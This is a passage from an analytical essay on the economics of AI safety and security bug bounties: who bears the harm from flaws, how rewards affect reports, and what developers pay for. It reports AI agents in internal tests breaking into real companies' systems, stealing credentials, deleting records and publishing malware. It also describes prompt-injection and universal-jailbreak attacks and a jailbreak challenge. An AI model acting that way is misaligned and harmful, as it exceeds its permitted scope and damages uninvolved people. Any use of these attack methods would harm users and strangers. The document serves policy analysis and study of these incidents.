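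The worst damage was to a company whose website had the same name as a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic also reported in September that a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January 2026.

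The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, they might never have connected the damage with the company, which would then have borne none of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to tell victims, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. A developer that looks for such incidents and admits to them bears more of the harm itself, so one interested only in money might prefer not to look.

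Anthropic spent money on its response. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and worked with the two organisations on repairs. It later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and gave METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, access to staff and records for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The July report does not mention compensating the victims.

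These incidents suggest that a developer can spend a lot after an accident while victims receive little or nothing. In the simple model, the value of an outsider's report depends on whether it would have saved the developer that money. A valid warning about the internet connection in Anthropic's tests would probably have been worth a lot, because the company could have disconnected the machines. It is less clear how much OpenAI or Anthropic would save from one more report that an agent sometimes behaves recklessly.

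### Fraud and biological misuse

Someone who sends money to a fraudster probably cannot tell whether an AI model wrote the fraudster's convincing messages, or which model did. The victim bears the loss unless their bank refunds them.

Ordinary online fraud leaves people in much the same position. Moore describes criminals who steal bank passwords and then advertise jobs to recruit "money mules". The mule receives stolen money, keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible payment. When the fraud is discovered, the mule is personally liable for the money already sent. The software vendor probably pays nothing, even if a flaw in its software helped the criminals steal the password.

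If investigators caught someone who had used a model to make a biological weapon, they might find his conversations in the developer's records, so the harm could be easier to trace than a typical fraud. The developer would have no such records if he had downloaded the model and run it on his own computer. Even with the conversations, investigators might struggle to show that he could not have got the same help from textbooks or another company's model.

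Developers' reporting policies roughly follow the order in the table. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Flaws that let someone copy a model by querying it were in scope 90% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. This pattern is consistent with companies caring most about their own losses, but they may also prefer reports of flaws they know how to fix.

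Piao and colleagues also matched 320 publicly reported AI incidents to companies in their sample. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the companies' policies focused on technical flaws. The comparison probably exaggerates this mismatch, because the incidents came from a public database that relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. They can easily screenshot a harmful answer, but they may not hear about a data loss if the company keeps quiet about it.

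### A difference of degree

Who bears the harm differs only in degree between security flaws and AI safety flaws. Infected computers have long attacked strangers, and OpenAI's agents may have attacked OpenAI itself. Safety flaws more often hurt people who have no contract with the developer and cannot trace the harm to it, so the developer probably bears a smaller share of the harm on average. But a particular safety flaw can harm its developer more than a particular security flaw harms a software vendor.

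The gap between the total harm and the developer's own loss is widest for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a jailbreak creates a one in ten million chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million, the figure used in the earlier table. If the developer is worth $500 billion and the disaster would bankrupt it, its own expected loss is $50,000, or 5% of the total. If investigators would trace only one such disaster in five back to the developer, its expected loss falls to $10,000, or 1%. With a fix rate of 0.9, a report would save the developer an expected $9,000, less than the $10,000 handling cost, so it would offer no bounty.

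If the disaster were ten times as bad, society's expected loss would rise to $10 million, but the developer's would stay the same, because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it. The developer has no financial reason to care about any damage beyond what would bankrupt it. Its owners and staff might still care a great deal, since a pandemic would threaten them and their families.

Even a small share of an enormous harm can cost a developer a lot of money. If the developer thought the chance of disaster was one in 10,000 instead of one in ten million, a 1% share would give it an expected loss of $10 million. It would have good reason to pay much more than the $35,000 maximum in Anthropic's jailbreak programme, if it could fix what researchers found. For the worst harms, the developer's bounty may therefore depend as much on how likely it thinks a disaster is as on how much of the damage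 it would bear.

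## What conventional bounties cost and what the money buys

Anthropic's top payment of $35,000 for a jailbreak could be generous or stingy, depending on how many more jailbreaks a larger sum would bring in. AI developers have published too little about their safety bounties for outsiders to tell. Conventional bounties have a longer record, which economists and computer scientists have studied in some detail.

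### What a programme costs

Two of the best-documented early bounty programmes paid for flaws in web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) reports that over three years Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox. Outsiders' reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories over that period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

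The programmes cost $485 and $658 a day, compared with roughly $500 for one developer on a browser security team, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while the most prolific of its own security researchers found 263. These comparisons make bounties look cheaper than they are, because the daily figures count only the rewards and leave out the time Google's staff spent checking reports. Employees also do other work besides finding flaws. Finifter and colleagues warned that a programme would be less useful to a vendor that loses less from a security incident, and many AI safety flaws cause the developer relatively little loss.

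Outsiders tend to find different flaws than a company's own staff do, so they offer more than cheaper labor. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, 2023) examined the same two browsers and recommended stronger incentives for outsiders to look for the types of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit.

Most programmes are smaller than Google's. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, used data collected around the start of 2019 to calculate that the average programme on HackerOne cost about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, which works out to roughly $540 per report. That annual cost was about 1.3 times their estimate of the first-year cost of hiring a software engineer in London, about $65,000. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that the total leaves out platform subscriptions and the work of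 sifting reports.

Walshe and Simpson expected 13 of the 156 reports to describe critical flaws, the most severe kind. That estimate is probably too high. They took the proportion from reports that companies had made public, in which the average critical flaw earned $7,924. At that rate, 13 critical flaws would cost $103,000, more than the average programme spent in total in a year.

### Whether more money brings more reports

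Economists measure how strongly supply responds to price by its elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in the price. Suppose a programme that pays $1,000 each for 100 reports a year doubles the reward, and the number of reports rises to 120. The elasticity is 20% divided by 100%, or 0.2. The programme's annual bill rises from $100,000 to $240,000, so each of the 20 extra reports costs it $7,000, mostly because it now pays double for the 100 reports it would have received anyway. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward would bring 100 extra reports at $3,000 each.

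Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of this elasticity for bug bounties, using private records from HackerOne, where Ng worked. The records covered more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. The estimate was low, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month and paid about $370 for each. If that programme had doubled its bounties, it could have expected between 5 and 10 extra reports a year on top of its usual 48.

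They took this as good news for small companies, which can get useful reports without paying much. A company's revenue and fame also made hardly any difference. A programme at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th.

The estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no measure of how severe each flaw was. Severe flaws earn more and are harder to find, so a programme that receives mostly severe ones will have a high average bounty and few reports, even if researchers care a lot about money. Programmes may also raise their bounties when the easy flaws have run out. Reports would then fall as bounties rose, and money would look less effective than it is. Sridhar and Ng used statistical techniques to address this reverse causation for two other variables, the time a company takes to resolve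 a report and the number of new programmes, but not for the bounty.

### Google's 2024 increase

A better test came in July 2024, when Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems. The programme's rewards had barely changed since 2013, and those for its lowest-priority systems stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December. Most of them worked at Google, and they had its internal records of 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. They also used a comparison group of 367 flaws from 199 researchers, reported to two other Google programmes, for abuse and for open-source software, whose published rewards had stayed about the same.

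After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more flaws a month, or roughly 37% more. The elasticity was 0.21, close to what Sridhar and Ng found. The comparison programmes received about 11% more, which could easily have been chance.

The money may not have caused even this modest overall rise. Wang and colleagues found a jump of about the same size at the moment of the change, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. When they excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the earlier total, the overall rise disappeared. Google had launched a separate cloud programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. That December it also gave a large grant to some of its best researchers, which drew them away from their usual work in the main programme.

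In the most sensitive systems, which Google calls Tier 0, researchers found six flaws in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after, a rise from about one every three months to more than three a month. The average payment for a Tier 0 flaw rose by 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626, giving an elasticity of 7.2. On those figures, each additional flaw cost Google about $17,600 in rewards, only slightly more than the average payment, because few of the flaws would have been reported at the old rewards. The number of reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from 1.5 a month to 5.7. Both increases remained when Wang and colleagues excluded the cloud products.

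I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 7.2.

This elasticity estimate is based on six flaws in the earlier period, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 32. It also uses the change in average payments. Using the 222% rise in the posted maximum instead gives an elasticity of about 4. Google redrew its tiers in the same month, which might account for some of the jump if reviewers had sorted earlier flaws differently. But even an elasticity of 2 would be about ten times the figure for flaws in general.

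| Flaws counted | Period | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid reports, median HackerOne programme | 2014–2020 | 0.1–0.2 | |
| All flaws, Google's main programme | 2023–2024 | 0.21 | 0.09–0.45 |
| High or critical severity, Google | 2023–2024 | 0.26 | 0.08–0.65 |
| Most sensitive systems (Tier 0), Google | 2023–2024 | 7.2 | 2.2–32 |

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Both found that paying more brings in few extra flaws overall. The large response to higher payments at Google came from a small group of flaws that Sridhar and Ng could not separate from the rest, and that would rarely be reported to a programme paying $370 a report. HackerOne's programme managers had similarly told them that the amount paid hardly matters to beginners but does matter to the best hackers, who have other offers.

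The third row of the table is more surprising because higher rewards had only a weak effect on the number of severe flaws found. Google's tiers describe how sensitive a system is, which is separate from how severe an attack on it is. The higher rewards seem to have changed where researchers looked more than how severe their discoveries were.

### Newcomers and veterans

After the increase, about as many new researchers joined Google's program each month as before, and most of them never found a genuine flaw. But a small group of those who joined after July 2024 were unusually productive and accounted for much of the rise in the overall total. Researchers who had already taken part found fewer flaws than before, but more of the valuable ones. Wang and colleagues think the higher rewards made harder targets worth their effort.

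The paper distinguishes professional researchers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental ones, who find flaws while using a product or look for them as a hobby. An incidental researcher needs enough money to justify writing up the report, and a larger reward makes little difference after that. Most participants seem to be incidental researchers, which would explain why larger rewards had so little effect overall.

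Google was the only large company known to have raised its rewards in that period, so it may have drawn some of the productive newcomers away from other companies' programmes. If every company had tripled its top reward at once, each would probably have gained less. The effect on Google may also have been temporary, since the number of Tier 0 flaws tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones.

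*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found a similar decline in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Reports peaked within weeks of a launch and then fell in inverse proportion to time to the power 0.4, so a typical programme would receive about a quarter as many in its 32nd week as in its first. Bounties rose as a programme aged, but not fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding bugs, so researchers did better by moving to a new programme.

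A programme's owner gains more from recruiting new researchers than from keeping existing ones. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme with twice as many researchers received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. They attribute this to differences in skill and outlook, because each researcher finds the flaws that suit her skills, runs out of ideas, and leaves others that somebody else will notice.

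Maillart and colleagues also estimated that each new programme launched in a given month reduced the number of reports to every existing one by between one and two that month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in their larger dataset, which included private programmes. They suggested that Maillart's team might have confused cause and effect, because companies may launch programmes when they see others receiving plenty of reports. But that would make new programmes coincide with more reports, so it would tend to hide the effect Maillart's team found. Another possible explanation is that private programmes, which have a steadier group of researchers, are less exposed to competition.

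### What else researchers want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that mattered to them in bounty work, then asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Money ranked first among the benefits, followed by learning, enjoyment and protection from legal action. Reputation ranked second to last, ahead only of merchandise and other gifts. The ratings imply that a bug hunter would put money above learning about 53% of the time, and above reputation about 80% of the time.

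The number of flaws found can have a low price elasticity even if bounty hunters rank money first in a survey. They may take up the work for the income but be unable to find many more flaws when one programme raises its price. When choosing between programmes, they ranked scope slightly above the reward, because a wide scope gives them more places to look. One interviewee preferred a programme with modest payments because he knew it well and could find more flaws there.

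The low ranking for reputation is some evidence against the theory, described earlier, that public credit can replace part of the cash. Reputation may matter more than researchers admit, or it may matter indirectly, since several interviewees said that a good reputation gets them invited to private programmes. Interviewees also valued published reports, but mainly for what they could learn from them. Eighteen of the 24 said they studied other people's discoveries.

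Researchers' worst complaint was slow replies or none at all, followed by disputes over how serious a flaw was and how much it should earn. Five interviewees suspected companies of tricking researchers to avoid paying them. One said he was more tempted to exploit a flaw himself when a programme frustrated him. A programme's owner could fix some of these problems without raising bounties, though prompt replies take staff time.

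A lack of legal protection deters some researchers from reporting flaws. Only four of the first 56 people Akgul and colleagues asked mentioned safe harbour as a benefit, but it scored well once it was on the list, and six interviewees said they would not consider a programme without it. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly a quarter said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared being sued. A company with no bounty programme cannot solve this by offering larger bounties, but it can adopt a disclosure policy, which costs much less than a programme.

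All these surveys reached people who already do bounty work, so anyone put off entirely by low pay or legal risk was unlikely to answer.

### Money and access in AI programmes

None of these studies measured how AI safety reports respond to payment, and AI has since changed how researchers find and report flaws. The browser figures end in 2013, HackerOne's end in early 2020, and Akgul's team recruited participants in 2019 and 2020. Wang and colleagues deliberately stopped their main analysis at the end of 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws and writing reports became common. These tools could make researchers more responsive to money, because someone who can search ten programmes at once can quickly move to the one that pays most. They have also led to a surge of worthless reports, and higher bounties would presumably attract more of those too.

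Subject to that caution, a low bounty probably does little to discourage ordinary safety reports. Someone who notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice has already done most of the work, like Google's incidental researchers. She needs an easy way to report it, a reply, and some assurance that the developer won't sue her or close her account.

Universal jailbreaks look more like Google's Tier 0 flaws. Few people can find them, the work may take weeks, and those people could earn more doing something else, so a low bounty could be a serious barrier. Anthropic's maximum is only about a third of the $101,010 top reward that Google's main programme set in 2024. But higher pay helped Google partly because anyone could join. In an invitation-only programme, talented newcomers can respond to a higher reward only if the developer admits them, so the developer may have to widen access before raising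 rewards helps much.

Google's later experience also suggests that access matters. In 2025 it added AI products to the scope of its abuse programme, one of the two programmes it had used for comparison. The number of flaws reported to the programme rose, and most of the additional high-quality reports were about the new AI products. AI tools were spreading at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the change in scope.

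The evidence that recognition motivates people is weaker than the evidence for money or access, at least among those who already hunt for bounties. Academics who study AI safety may care more about being able to publish. The non-disclosure agreements in Anthropic's and OpenAI's private programmes limit publication, which also deprives other researchers of the examples most of them learn from.

A developer that bears little of the harm would not pay much even if researchers were very responsive to bounties. In the second row of the earlier table, a report was worth $17,000 to the developer after handling costs. Its most profitable bounty would be about $2,800 if the elasticity were constant at 0.2, and about $15,000 if it were constant at 7. Both are well below the $200,000 that society would want it to offer.

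## What AI developers pay for and what they exclude

If developers pay mainly to avoid their own losses, they should offer the most for flaws that expose their models or code, less for flaws that hurt customers, and very little for flaws that hurt strangers. Their published rules follow this order fairly well, but their published prices often don't. For several months in 2026, for example, OpenAI offered far more for a biological jailbreak than it typically paid for a flaw that gave access to a customer's account.

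### What 264 companies accept

The study of 264 companies by Piao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives the broadest picture of the rules. They drew the companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample ranges from developers of large models to makers of coding assistants and data analysis tools. In 2025 they looked for each company's reporting policy on websites, bounty platforms and search engines, and recorded which kinds of AI flaw the company accepted or refused.

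Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws, though about half of the model developers did. Seven companies refused AI reports outright. A company may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

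The table shows how often the policies accepted each type of flaw when they mentioned it. The last column is a judgement about who usually suffers first.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Mentioned | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | Customers |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 8 | Customers or the company |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 10 | The developer |
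| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | Customers |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | Users or strangers |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | Often strangers |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 7 | Users |

Companies nearly always accept reports of exposed data or copied models and usually refuse reports of jailbreaks, as the theory predicts. Hallucinations fit the theory less well. A false answer hurts the customer who relies on it, and that customer can complain or leave, so a company worried about its own losses has some reason to care. But only one policy in seven accepts reports of hallucinations. False answers may be so common that a company learns little from paying for individual reports.

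The counts are so small that if three more companies had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have doubled from 27% to 55%. The companies that mention a flaw are also not a random sample, because some may have listed jailbreaks only after receiving too many reports of them.

Piao and colleagues' comparison with 320 public incidents shows a similar pattern. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and inputs designed to fool a model, which accounted for less than 10% of the incidents. However, a count of incidents doesn't measure severity, so one offensive answer counts as much as one stolen model.

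Only 33 bug bounty programs published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The nine that paid more often described their AI products as core assets, which fits the idea that companies pay to protect what they value. None of the 33 offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one. The comparison leaves out companies that refuse to pay for AI flaws.

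Legal protection is more common than payment. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI flaws include some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't. Under its early bounty rules, OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour but refused to pay for the results. Safe harbour is a cheap way to encourage reports that a developer doesn't think are worth paying for. But companies that mention AI also tend to have fuller policies in general, so their safe harbour may have little to do with AI. For example, they are about twice as likely to say how quickly they will respond.

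### The current programmes

The largest developers have changed their rules and prices since that study. The table gives the latest published terms of five programmes.

| Programme | Top reward | What it pays for | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security (November 2026) | $30,000 base for critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, about $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in its products and systems | Model answers with no security effect, under its earlier rules |
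| OpenAI safety (March 2026) | $7,500 | Harmful actions by agents, reliable prompt injection, leaks of proprietary information, ways to evade bans | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI biology (July 2026) | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biological test | All other subjects |
| Anthropic model safety (March 2026) | $35,000 | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Narrow or already known jailbreaks |
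| Google AI products (October 2025) | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Rogue actions on a user's account, data leaks, model theft | Jailbreaks and alignment problems |

OpenAI's safety bounty covers three groups of problems, and rewarding reports about two of them mainly protects OpenAI. One is proprietary information, including model answers that reveal how its models reason. A competitor might use such text to improve its own model, so OpenAI would bear much of the loss. Another is account and platform integrity, which covers ways to get around a suspension or defeat the company's controls on automated use. The third group, on agents, also includes one kind of harm to the company, in which an OpenAI agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.

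The rest of the group on agents mostly covers harm to customers. A researcher can earn a reward for showing that an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak private information, as long as the attack works at least half the time. This threshold excludes some flaws that could do a lot of damage. A prompt injection that worked 5% of the time wouldn't qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to 10,000 people would hijack about 500 assistants. The victims are customers whether or not an attack meets the threshold, so the threshold probably has more to do with the cost of checking reports than with who bears the harm.

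OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and the report includes discrete steps to fix them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the company says it rewards bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general product improvements. The flaw must also be in an active OpenAI product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were running in internal tests, where no outside researcher could have examined them. The safety bounty therefore could not have covered some of the company's most serious known safety failures.

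Google's rules for AI products are similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google says it "cares deeply" about jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems but does not think a bounty is the right way to handle content problems. It asks people to report those through the product. But it pays for some consequences of prompt injection. For example, a researcher can qualify by reporting that a planted calendar invitation makes a user's assistant take actions the user never intended. The person affected in that example is a Google user, whereas someone harmed by the answer to a jailbreak may not be.

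Microsoft and Meta also accept reports of some AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mostly to adjust bounty amounts and grading, and had published a separate severity scale for AI. Meta pays less when, for example, a flaw gives only limited internal access.

### Prices that do not follow the developer's losses

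Before November 2026, OpenAI would have paid $6,500 for a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one click, according to an example in its announcement of its new prices. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the same flaw could now earn $51,577 with bonuses. In July, OpenAI had raised its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. For almost four months, it therefore offered nearly eight times as much for a jailbreak that might harm anyone as for an account takeover that would harm a paying customer.

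The gap is much smaller now. The base reward for a critical security flaw is up to $30,000, and three bonuses can increase it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published totals imply a third multiplier, of 1.15, for the most loyal researchers. Together, the three bonuses raise a $30,000 reward to about $51,600 and a $100,000 reward to about $172,000. A newcomer who reports an ordinary critical flaw in an old feature will still earn less than someone who finds a universal biological jailbreak.

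OpenAI may still be acting in its own interests. Suppose a jailbreak report costs $10,000 to handle and has an even chance of leading to a repair. In the simple model, a developer that cared only about money would offer $50,000 if leaving such a jailbreak unreported would cost it $220,000. In the earlier example of a $500 billion company to which one disaster in five is traced, an unreported jailbreak would cost $220,000 on average if it had about a 1 in 450,000 chance of causing a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

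A large reward also needn't cost much overall, because the developer pays only if somebody succeeds. A large reward that few people claim can cost less than hundreds of small ones.

OpenAI has also paid little for some flaws that threatened OpenAI itself, which is harder to explain. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI exploited a flaw in the software that runs OpenAI's discussion forum. They obtained login tokens, some of which worked for employees' ChatGPT accounts, and could reach a private code repository through one of those accounts. According to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*, the repository is thought to hold important software and algorithms behind the company's models, but not the weights. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

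OpenAI could have paid much more than $6,500 for the report of a route into its private code. *Security on the path to AGI* had already announced a maximum bounty of $100,000 for exceptional findings. With a handling cost of $10,000 and a 90% chance of repair, the simple model would produce a $6,500 bounty only if OpenAI expected to lose about $26,000 from the flaw, which is implausibly low for a flaw of this kind.

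More likely, reward tables are a poor guide to what a company stands to lose. A company may pay little because researchers will report security flaws anyway, or because nobody has updated its reward table. Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's old rewards as rather low compared with its competitors', and reports that another team received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. According to Help Net Security, the November increase more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. OpenAI's expected losses are unlikely to have risen that much so suddenly.

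In its earlier abuse rules, Google said it placed a high priority on protecting its models' architecture and weights because they include sensitive intellectual property. But Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for model theft, compared with $20,000 for making a leading product take rogue actions on a user's account. Someone who got at the weights by breaking into a sensitive server might earn far more, because Google's reviewers award the higher of the amounts in its abuse and security tables.

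None of these AI rewards comes close to the top of the conventional market. Google offers up to $1.5 million for taking lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without the owner clicking on anything (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, 2026). The victim is a customer both here and when an AI assistant is hijacked, but the phone flaw can earn 50 times as much. Spyware firms and governments also want to buy such flaws, and in Gal-Or and colleagues' model this competition raises the optimal bounty. Competition seems to explain the difference better than the developer's share of the harm does.

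### The reasons companies give

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the supposed flaw was expected behaviour, five said such flaws could not be reproduced, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch them. Companies that exclude AI flaws rarely say that somebody else bears the harm.

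Calling an issue "expected behaviour" explains very little by itself, because the company decides what to expect. Skyscanner, a travel search company, describes some issues as acceptable behaviour for a language model. That is reasonable if its chatbot gives a dull answer about flights. But a chatbot that reliably helps people commit fraud is just as harmful when its developer expected it to.

A lack of impact can also be a fair objection. OpenAI refuses to pay for jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine, and fixing them would prevent hardly any harm. But the objection depends on whose losses count as impact. Asana, which makes project management software, excludes flaws with no measurable *security* impact, and so leaves out harm that occurs without a breach. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says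 jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the impact on users hard to assess. But when a user asks for help with a weapon, the intended victim is someone else. Of all the stated reasons, this is the closest to an admission that a company counts harm to its users and leaves out harm to everyone else. The same post does acknowledge that jailbreaks have real negative effects on Google's systems, and says the company is constantly working on defences.

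The policies accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 cases and jailbreaks in 3 of 11. Difficulty reproducing flaws cannot explain this difference, because language models can give different answers to the same input in either case. A universal jailbreak is also reliable by definition.

The claim that jailbreaks cannot be fixed is more persuasive. Google warns that any model may have an infinite number of them, which would leave little reason to pay for individual ones, regardless of who was harmed. Google also finds it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and therefore who reported one first. But prompt injection is also hard to eliminate, and companies still pay for reports of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for some jailbreaks, by limiting their private programmes to one dangerous subject.

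### Telling these reasons apart from cost-shifting

A company is shifting costs if it excludes a flaw because the damage falls on other people. To detect this, an outsider would compare flaws that are equally hard to check and fix but hurt different people. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are probably the closest pair. Both use text to make a model do something it shouldn't, and neither has a complete fix. Companies are much more willing to pay for reports of prompt injection, which hurts their customers, than for reports of jailbreaks, and this is some evidence of cost-shifting.

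A developer can limit the damage from prompt injection without changing the model, for example by making an assistant ask before it sends an email. The harm is also easier to demonstrate than harm from a jailbreak. A researcher can show private data passing between two of her own accounts, but she has no comparable way to show that a jailbreak would have helped someone hurt another person.

Changes over time would be better evidence of why developers refuse to pay for jailbreak reports. If a new law made developers pay for more of the harm from jailbreaks, and they then began buying more reports though the technology hadn't changed, they had probably refused earlier because the harm fell on others. If they began to pay only after building a defence they could repair, their claim that they had excluded jailbreaks because they couldn't fix them would be more credible. Anthropic's history fits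 the second pattern. Its 2024 rewards were for testing a new protective system, and its current ones apply only to jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. But Anthropic had its own reasons to build those filters, so this doesn't settle why other developers have not done the same.

The two explanations can be hard to separate even for conventional flaws, as Google's 2026 decision on open-source software shows. Google had paid since 2022 for reports of flaws in software that it gives away, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under that programme. Its stated reason was the work of handling a flood of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).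 But Google said it might still accept reports about some of the same kind of code if the flaws affected its Cloud products, which it sells.

The simple model predicts this outcome. When handling costs rise, a company first stops buying the reports that are worth least to it, and these are likely to include flaws in free software that other people run. Google could be telling the truth about the large number of bad reports and still be choosing what to stop paying for based on who bears the harm. The programme is also evidence against a stronger version of the theory, since Google paid for such flaws for four years when it could have left the problem to the people who used the software.

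Developers hold most of the records needed to judge whether the jailbreaks they exclude from bounties can be fixed. They know how many people report jailbreaks through unpaid forms and how often those reports lead to a change. Google has said that about one in six reports in the first year of its AI bounties led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of its wider bounty programme. So the AI flaws it agreed to consider were no harder to act on than conventional ones. If reports of excluded jailbreaks had led to changes at a similar rate, it would be difficult to justify excluding them as unfixable.

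A developer's spending outside its bounty also matters. A company that refuses to buy jailbreaks from strangers but employs a large team to find and block them is still dealing with the harm itself, and may have decided that a bounty is a poor way to do the work. A company that cuts both the bounty and the team is harder to excuse. More of the successful reports may soon become public. Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, its main bounty programme will automatically publish reports that researchers submit from 1 December 2026 and that earn $10,000 or more. Readers will be able to see from these reports what Google values, but the reports it rejected will not be included.

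### What safety bounties have produced

Developers have published only scattered results from their safety bounties and contests.

| Programme | Response | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | 1,500 entries | 20 prizes of $500 in credits |
| Google's first year of AI bounties, 2023–24 | More than 140 reports, about 23 of which led to a mitigation | More than $50,000 |
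| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants, four winning teams | $55,000 |
| OpenAI's safety bounty, before July 2026 | 6 rewarded reports | An average of $250 in the latest three months |

OpenAI's researchers reportedly learned nothing valuable from its contest. Google did better by asking for specific kinds of flaw. If its first-year total was close to $50,000, it paid roughly $2,200 for each report that led to a mitigation. According to Expert Insights, Google had paid more than $430,000 in total by the time it launched its separate AI programme in October 2025. It must therefore have paid several times as much in the second year as in the first.

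Anthropic's challenge had a much narrower aim. Participants had to get a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the new classifiers, to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model in a week. Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with different jailbreaks for different levels.

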